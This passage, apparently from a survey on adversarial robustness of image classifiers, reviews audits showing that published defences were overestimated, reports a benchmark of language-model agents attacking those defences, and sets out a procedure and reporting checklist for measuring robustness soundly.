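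The class detectors were harder to attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected them to be robust. The defence uses adversarial examples to train one detector for each of the ten classes to accept images of its own class and reject the others. In one version, an ordinary classifier predicts a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image.

The attack in the original evaluation first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. But only the detector for the predicted class decides whether the image is rejected. If the classifier predicts "dog", raising the "truck" detector's score uses up the perturbation budget and the "dog" detector still rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues picked a target class, pushed the classifier to predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for each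 of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result.

With thresholds set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack on the version without a separate classifier lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is less than adversarial training alone achieves. Doubling the steps to 200 and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. Because the detectors are also ordinary networks with no sign of gradient masking, the remaining accuracy is probably close to the true figure.

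### Defences that optimise during prediction

Some defences run a small optimisation for every image they classify, to clean the image or adjust the network. Standard attacks don't account for this step. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of these defences and compared each with its base model, the same classifier without the added step.

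The figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except for the feature corrections, where it was 2/255. The second column shows how many times more computation a prediction takes.

| What the defence does | Computation | Original attack | Re-test | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilises features with a differential equation (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Moves the image to raise the loss for all labels | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
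| Moves the image until a discriminator finds it clean (AID-Purifier) | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores structure shared by natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Moves the image towards its predicted label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Takes one step towards what a discriminator finds clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Finds an image whose altered copies get similar outputs | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
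| Corrects features layer by layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model (ADP) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The original accuracy for the layer-by-layer corrections comes from a reconstruction by Croce and colleagues. The proposers had reported 50%.

The five base models that were already substantially robust gained nothing from the defences. Four scored lower with the defence than without it, though three of them lost two points or less. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so the results are better read as no gain than as harm. With the slowest defence, a prediction that normally takes a hundredth of a second takes about five seconds.

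ADP, which cleans images with a generative model related to those in DiffPure, raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7%. Croce and colleagues describe the gains among the non-robust models as minor, but this one is substantial. Their attack took only ten steps, so a longer one might lower the figure. Adversarial training also gives considerably more robustness without slowing prediction.

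The defence that moves an image towards its predicted label couldn't have worked, even in principle. If the classifier has already mislabelled the image, the defence makes it more confident in the wrong label. Apart from rare numerical effects, the defence changes no labels, so every adversarial example for the base model also fools the defended one. The added confidence flattens the loss, which stalls attacks that rely on gradients or scores. An attack that used only labels, with 10,000 queries per image, left both models with 66.6% accuracy. Adversarial examples made on the base model lowered both models' accuracy to 63.7%.

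Several of the original tests also misused AutoAttack. They ran it on the base model and passed the resulting images to the defended system, but by default AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails. SODEF's base model resisted AutoAttack on 53.9% of images, so more than half of the "attacked" images were clean. SODEF scored 60.9% in this test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues passed on the most damaging perturbation found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the base model.

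AID-Purifier appeared to help on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where it raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at a budget of 12/255. A longer attack lowered the second figure to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training reaches more than 40% on the same data, so the base model was unusually weak.

### Sabre and a fault in the test code

Sabre is a defence that cleans an image by filtering its frequencies and reconstructing it. Diallo and Patras presented it in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) argues that the Sabre paper made mathematically impossible claims and that its own figures were enough to show that the evaluation had gone wrong.

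Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the problem to the evaluation code, where an error was masking the gradients. The dispute then went through three rounds:

1. Carlini corrected one line of the original code, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.
2. Diallo and Patras responded by adding a component that their published paper had not described. Carlini found a second error in this version. Changing one more line took robust accuracy below the baseline.
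3. After Carlini released his findings, they changed the defence again. His answer was to comment out a single line.

Software that computes gradients records each operation so that it can work backwards from the loss to the pixels. A single line of code can easily break that record, which leaves the attack without a useful gradient even though the defended system classifies images exactly as before.

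The replies changed the version of Sabre being tested. Peer reviewers had accepted the original design, whose reported robustness came from a faulty measurement. A new component might have made Sabre robust, but that claim would have needed its own evaluation, and each revision failed when Carlini tested it.

### Ensemble everything everywhere and a fault in the attack

Errors in code can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which combines a single network's predictions across several resolutions of the same image. Zhang and colleagues attacked it later that year, using repeated restarts to refine each perturbation, and reported that its accuracy fell almost to zero.

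A reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent...* (2025), found that many of the perturbations exceeded the attack's limit of 8/255. One example in the reply reaches 83/255, which is about a third of the brightness range and plainly visible. According to the reply, Zhang and colleagues didn't know this.

An attack with restarts can exceed its perturbation budget if the budget is measured from the previous restart's result instead of from the original image. Eleven restarts of 8/255 each could then add up to 88/255. Comparing the final images with the originals, separately from the attack code, would catch any excess, whatever its cause.

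The objection is sound, because accuracy under much larger perturbations doesn't measure robustness at 8/255. But the objection doesn't show that the defence is robust at 8/255, which would require testing it against an equally well-adapted attack that stays within that limit.

### How far the failures generalise

These audits can't show how often defences fail in general, because the auditors chose which ones to test. Tramèr and colleagues picked ME-Net partly because it resembled defences that had already failed. Publication adds another bias, because an auditor who tried and failed to break a defence would have had little to publish. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many at once.

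The same paper counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It also found 1,652 papers that may propose a defence, so independent researchers have probably never tested most of the proposed defences.

The audits give firmer evidence about the reliability of proposers' own measurements. All nine accuracies that Croce and colleagues checked were too high, by 4.7 to 52.5 percentage points. Across the two audits, a published adaptive test did not reliably distinguish defences that kept some robustness from those that kept none. Selection could explain the number of complete failures, but it less convincingly explains why the proposers' tests consistently overestimated robustness. Proposers who stop testing when an attack fails will tend to overestimate it.

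### Language models as auditors

Testing more defences would reduce selection bias, but each test takes expert work. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. AutoAttack had been tried on four of their thirteen defences, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether language-model agents that can write and run code do better.

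Carlini and colleagues used automatic filters to find 1,652 possible defences among 612,495 papers posted over ten years. They narrowed these by hand to 211 with public code and sufficiently different ideas. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours' work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations. The selection is much broader than in earlier audits, but it favours defences whose code still works.

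The 75 defences include 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which re-implements known defences in short, clear code. For each defence, the agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within that budget. An attack counts as successful if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

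Models that had to write an attack in one go never succeeded, even in eight attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, get a one-step attack working, and extend that attack to many steps. The table shows how many of the 51 research defences each model had completed each stage for, as of March 2025. The last column shows the average accuracy left after the attacks, compared with 85.8% on unaltered images.

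| Model | Runs | Differentiable | One-step attack | Full attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences (75%) in the exercises and 6 of 51 in research code, according to the table. A caption elsewhere in the paper gives 9 for research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on research code but worse on the exercises, where it broke 13.

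Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures on research code came at the first stage, before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Much of the gap therefore comes from the models' difficulty with untidy software. Attacks cost only $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for o1.

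The version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at ICML 2025 reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These figures describe models available in 2025 and may be a poor guide to how later ones perform.

A perfect attacker wouldn't score 100%, because some of the 51 defences are forms of adversarial training that work. One of these, TRADES, has 85.4% clean accuracy in the benchmark, so a successful attack would have to reduce its accuracy to less than half of that, 42.7%. Croce and colleagues found that a network trained with TRADES kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack.

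Several other defences appear in both the benchmark and the two expert audits, which allows a rough comparison, though the implementations may differ in detail.

| Defence | Clean | Best agent, March 2025 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | under 0.2% |
| Search for an image whose altered copies get similar outputs | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| One step towards what a discriminator finds clean | 91.3% | 64.4% | 12.6% |
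| ADP | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| EMPIR, an ensemble of low-precision networks | 73.9% | 73.7% | 1.5% |

The agents nearly matched the experts on two defences but had almost no effect on two others that the experts had severely weakened, so a defence may still be weak even if an agent fails to break it. For the same reason, the 83.7% accuracy that the agents left *Ensemble everything everywhere* with does little to settle the dispute about that defence. No agent produced a working attack on DiffPure. Even Lee and Kim's attack would have counted as a failure on the benchmark, because it left DiffPure with 46.84% accuracy, just over half of its 91.1% on the benchmark's clean images.

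## How to measure the robustness of a hardened model

Nearly every defence that failed in those audits had passed its proposers' own tests. The attacks in those tests typically ignored part of the system, stopped too early or followed a useless gradient. A sound procedure has to guard against each of these mistakes:

1. State the threat model, which means the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets.
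2. Attack the complete system, including every filter, detector and random step.
3. Run AutoAttack, in the version that suits the model.
4. Design at least one attack for this particular defence.
5. Score each image by the worst result that any of the attacks achieved on it.
6. Run comparable attacks on the undefended model and on an adversarially trained one.

### The threat model and the system under test

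A complete threat model for a CIFAR-10 test might specify untargeted attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1. It might also specify that the attacker knows the weights and all preprocessing but not future random draws, and submits each image once.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the perturbation budgets for its leaderboard so that researchers could compare models. It uses the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. A single budget doesn't show how quickly protection fades as perturbations grow, so *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports accuracy at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

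The perturbation budget applies to the image the attacker submits, before any cleaning or resizing. The tester should check the size of every final perturbation with separate code, because a multi-stage attack can exceed the budget, as in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024).

The attack has to run on the complete system as deployed, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps that have no usable gradient and expectation over transformation (EOT) for random ones. If the tester has rebuilt any part of the defence, its outputs on clean images should match those of the original. Carlini's first test of stochastic activation pruning went wrong because the rebuilt defence did not match the original.

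### AutoAttack's four parts

Two settings often weaken PGD: a badly chosen step size and the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that the tester doesn't have to choose either. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
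- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again aiming at nine labels.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

The attacks run in this order, and each one receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps, so an image that survives every attack has been through 1,900 steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries.

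APGD begins with a step of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a 100-step run, it checks progress after 22 steps, again after 41, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size and continues from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. The attack therefore searches widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

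The DLR loss, short for "difference of logits ratio", deals with very large logits. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 2 and the next two labels have 1 and 0, the loss is −1/2. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −100/200, which is the same value. A defence therefore can't weaken the attack just by enlarging its logits, whereas with cross-entropy that can reduce the gradient to zero.

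Four CIFAR-10 defences show why AutoAttack needs several attacks. The budgets are 8/255 or 0.031, which is almost the same.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
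| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the first network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks differ by less than half a percentage point. On the second, APGD-CE finds almost no adversarial examples, and on the last, FAB finds none. A tester who had used only the attack that failed on either of these two networks would have overestimated its robustness by about 40 to 60 percentage points.

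Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. All but one were less accurate under attack than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts. Testing with PGD alone can still overstate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a fast form of adversarial training that kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

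Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests a quarter of the images, uses 40 steps instead of 100 and leaves out FAB. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than on RobustBench. This shortcut is reasonable if the paper discloses it, but the result shouldn't appear in a table as an ordinary AutoAttack score.

### Why AutoAttack is only a minimum

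Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Its settings are the same for every model, so it can't exploit a weakness peculiar to one design.

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.50%, from the 52.4% its proposers had reported. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, which reduced it to 7.40%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the defence reduced it to almost zero. AutoAttack caught most of the overestimate, but someone relying on it alone would still have overestimated the defence's robustness.

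Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for a particular defence by first reading the paper for reasons why the defence might still fail, then studying its source code for more. They tested each suspicion with an experiment. A tester might suspect, for example, that a denoiser in front of a classifier preserves broad, smooth changes, or that an attack on a detector pushes up a score the detector never checks. The tester should be able to say which part of the defence an attack is meant to overcome, and show from intermediate results that it did.

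A custom attack can also fail on images where AutoAttack succeeds. ME-Net, the defence that drops pixels and fills them in, kept 18.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with ordinary training and 26.3% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues' custom attack left 15% and 32%, so it was stronger against the ordinarily trained version, while AutoAttack was stronger against the adversarially trained one. The two groups may not have used identical copies of the model or the same images, but the results are a good reason to run both attacks.

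### Scoring each image by its worst result

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on ten images that the model normally classifies correctly. Attack A fools the model on images 1 to 5, and attack B on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%. The model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is 20%.

An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, because the attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Averaging the two results or taking the lower one would give 50%, which is too high. AutoAttack scores each image by this rule, which is why the last column of the table above is lower than any of the others. For bilateral adversarial training, accuracy was 31.19% under the strongest single attack and 29.35% under the four combined. The same rule applies across restarts, target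 labels and attacks designed for the defence, provided they all use the same threat model.

Reports of robust accuracy should also state the denominator. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Some studies divide only by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 60 of those 90 after it, its robust accuracy is 60% by the first definition and 67% by the second.

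### Randomised models

AutoAttack has a separate version for models whose predictions vary between runs. At each step, APGD averages 20 gradients computed at the same image. Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the attack on average over 20 predictions, and it is limited to 1,000 iterations because each one takes longer. This version omits FAB because FAB's images lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a small random variation can restore the correct one. Both forms of APGD search for any wrong label instead of nine particular ones.

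AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single evaluation, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the software. If an image fools a randomised model on one draw in five, the attack may happen to see the error, record a success and stop looking for a better image. A fresh draw will then probably give the correct label, so the defence will look more robust than it is.

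Scoring a randomized classifier by its worst result across several attacks can make it look less robust than it is. Suppose it gets a clean image wrong 5% of the time, and we test it once on that image with each of four attacks that have no effect. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and we would wrongly attribute that mistake to the attacks. Croce and Hein instead choose, for each image, the attack that does best on average over five runs. Choosing the attack on one set of runs and scoring it on another is safer still.

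A report on a random defence should state how many random draws the attack averages for each gradient and how many the defence uses for each prediction. The attack should average enough draws that doubling the number no longer lowers the model's accuracy. For both attacked and clean images, the report should also give the average accuracy on a single try and the share of images that the model classifies correctly on every one of, say, ten tries.

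### Detectors

A detector's results depend on how readily it rejects clean images. Suppose an attack produces 600 misclassified images out of 1,000. With a strict threshold, the detector catches 570 of those, so the attack succeeds on 3% of the 1,000 images. With a more lenient threshold, it catches 450, and the attack succeeds on 15%. However, the strict threshold may also reject one clean image in 20.

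Fixing the false-alarm rate makes detectors comparable. The tester sets each detector's threshold so that it rejects 1% of a set of clean images, checks that rate on other clean images, and then reports the share of adversarial images the detector catches. A service that receives 10,000 clean images a day would wrongly reject about 100 at this rate, compared with 500 at 5%. A score that summarizes performance over all thresholds, such as the chance that an adversarial image scores higher than a clean one, can be high even if the detector catches few adversarial images at a 1% false-alarm rate.

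The attacker should know the detector's threshold, and an attack should count as successful only if the system accepts the image and mislabels it. Reporting results for the classifier and detector separately can hide how often attacks succeed against both, because the images that fool the classifier most easily may not be the ones that get past the detector.

### Comparing with an ordinary model and adversarial training

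Running the attack on the undefended model shows whether the attack works. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial hardening to below 10% accuracy. If an undefended network keeps 20% or more at a standard budget, the attack is probably too weak to test the defence well. Comparing the defended model with an adversarially trained network shows whether the defence is competitive.

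Comparison with the ordinary model also shows how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the size of this reduction depends heavily on which ordinary model is used. The robust ImageNet models on RobustBench averaged 17.88 points below the best ordinary model but only 8.52 below ordinary models of matching design. The matched model is the better comparison for judging a defence, because the larger gap also reflects differences in architecture. A buyer who could use any model may care more about the larger gap.

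If a defence adds a step to an adversarially trained network, the network also needs testing without that step. Otherwise the added step gets credit for robustness the network already had.

### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, so Croce and colleagues admit only models on which they expect it to be reliable. A model must meet three technical conditions:

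- Its output must generally have a non-zero gradient with respect to the image, which rules out defences that rely on rounding the input.
- It must always give the same output for the same image.
- It must not run an optimisation each time it classifies an image.

For a leaderboard entry, a public paper must describe the method, and the developers must share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry can appear temporarily without the model, marked as unverified. If another attack reduces the model's accuracy further, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure.

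These conditions exclude many of the defences in the earlier sections. Diffusion purifiers and dropout during prediction are random, and total variation minimisation solves an optimisation problem for every picture. PCA projection, blurring and an ordinary trained denoiser could qualify. A purifier's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence about its quality, and an AutoAttack score that a paper reports for a purifier does not meet the leaderboard's conditions. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but they value reliable measurements over including every kind of defence.

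In July 2026, Bunzel listed these leading entries:

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 figure in 2021 was 66.56%. Both of the current leading models combine adversarial training with MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in a network's features. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients, and report that an attack adapted to it lowers accuracy slightly but leaves it well above that of the network without MeanSparse. The leading figures are therefore probably a little too high.

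### Checks for gradient masking

A tester can routinely check for the symptoms of gradient masking. Each check relies on a condition that must hold if the attack is working properly.

An attack that keeps the best image it has found cannot get weaker with more steps, so the tester should double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) plots accuracy and loss against the number of steps and finds that both level off smoothly. Levelling off does not by itself show that the attack is strong, because accuracy is also flat when the gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress from the start. Croce and Hein also found that PGD with a fixed step size tended to settle at a poor solution, whichever step size they chose.

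A large enough attack budget must drive accuracy down to chance or below. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can make every image the same grey, so a classifier can get only 10% of CIFAR-10 images right, where the ten classes are equally common. Higher accuracy at that budget means the attack did worse than simply turning every image grey. The tester should raise the budget in stages and plot the accuracy, which should fall steadily.

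White-box attacks should beat black-box ones because they have more information. AutoAttack therefore issues a warning if Square Attack, which is black-box, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing k-Winners-Take-All, where the difference was more than 10 points. A smaller difference can also occur with a defence that works. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack left 88.56% accuracy and the best gradient-based attack left 90.57%, but the network kept 88.50% under all four attacks combined. The warning means that the gradient-based attacks missed some adversarial examples and the tester should investigate further.

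Random search should not find errors that gradient-based attacks miss. To check this, the tester takes each image that survives those attacks, draws many random perturbations within the budget, and sees whether any of them changes the model's label to a wrong one. If one in 10,000 of the possible perturbations causes an error, 100,000 draws will almost certainly find one, and a competent gradient-based attack should have found one much sooner. Passing this check is weak evidence, because the perturbations that fool a classifier are usually far too rare to find by chance.

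Before running an attack, it also helps to count the zeros in the gradient, which takes one line of code. On the neural level sets network, Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, which made PGD fail. PGD began to work after they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no label.

### Sampling error

A test on a limited number of images gives only an estimate of accuracy on all such images. If the measured accuracy is p and the test used n images, an approximate 95% interval is

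p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

For 70% accuracy on 1,000 images, the square root is 0.0145 and the margin is about 3 percentage points. For 40% on 60 images, as in the test of the shopping agent with JPEG, the margin is about 12 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 28% to 52%. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the margin at 70% falls to 0.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the model classifies none of 100 attacked images correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true accuracy could still be as high as about 3%.

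Two defences tested on the same images can differ reliably even if their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose defence A scores 71% and defence B 69% on the same 1,000 images, each with a margin of about 3 points. If only A is right on 30 images and only B is right on 10, they get the same result on the other 960, so those images don't help show which is better. If the defences were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses it to compare attacks by counting the images that only one of them breaks. Other people can run the test only if researchers publish results for each image, or at least these counts.

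The confidence interval for robust accuracy reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. It doesn't account for the error from a weak attack, which always makes the model look more robust than it is, and testing more images won't correct that error. An estimate of 70% ± 1 under a weak attack can be further from the true value than 50% ± 5 under a strong one.

### What a robustness figure leaves out

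Attacks give only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, however many the tester runs, so they cannot prove that the model is robust. A certificate gives a lower bound, and the two bounds are occasionally close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for provable guarantees. AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and a certificate guaranteed 93.32%, which placed the true worst-case accuracy within a range of 0.64 points. The gap is far wider for most image classifiers.

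Both bounds apply only to the chosen norm and budget. For example, an attacker who completely changes 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image can far exceed an L-infinity budget of 8/255 while leaving 98% of the image untouched. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses changes of this size to attack models hardened against L-infinity perturbations. *Auto-ART* tests models under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, the last of which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Rotations, shadows, stickers and unusual camera angles need separate tests. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in use.

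An average over all images can hide weak classes. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models hardened against L-infinity attacks did much worse on deer under attack than expected from their clean accuracy on deer. When some mistakes, such as missing a stop sign, matter more than others, the report should give accuracy for each class.

### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues published a longer checklist in 2019 and warned that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, so a defence can satisfy every item and still be useless. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers that checklist point by point, but under "State a precise threat model" it lists features the defence doesn't have, such as a detector or a denoiser, and gives no norm or budget. Answers to a checklist are useful only if they give readers enough detail to repeat the test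 or find fault with it.

A report on a hardened image classifier should include:

- the norm, the budget, the range of pixel values, the attacker's knowledge and the number of tries;
- clean accuracy and robust accuracy on the same images, with the number of images and a 95% interval;
- the AutoAttack version, any changes to its settings and any warnings it gave;
- a description of the attack designed for this defence, including its loss, steps, restarts and the way it gets a gradient through each added step;
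- robust accuracy with each image scored by its worst result, alongside the figure for each attack alone;
- the same results for the undefended model, for an adversarially trained model of the same design, and for the system without its new component;
- plots of accuracy against the number of steps and against the budget, with results for a black-box attack and random search;
- for a random defence, the number of draws in the attack and in each prediction, with both single-try and repeated-try accuracy;
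- for a detector, the share of adversarial images it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, and how often an attack gets past the whole system;
- the code, the trained weights and the finished adversarial images.

The last item saves other researchers the most work. Carlini and colleagues note that rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences for the audit took five times as long as attacking them.
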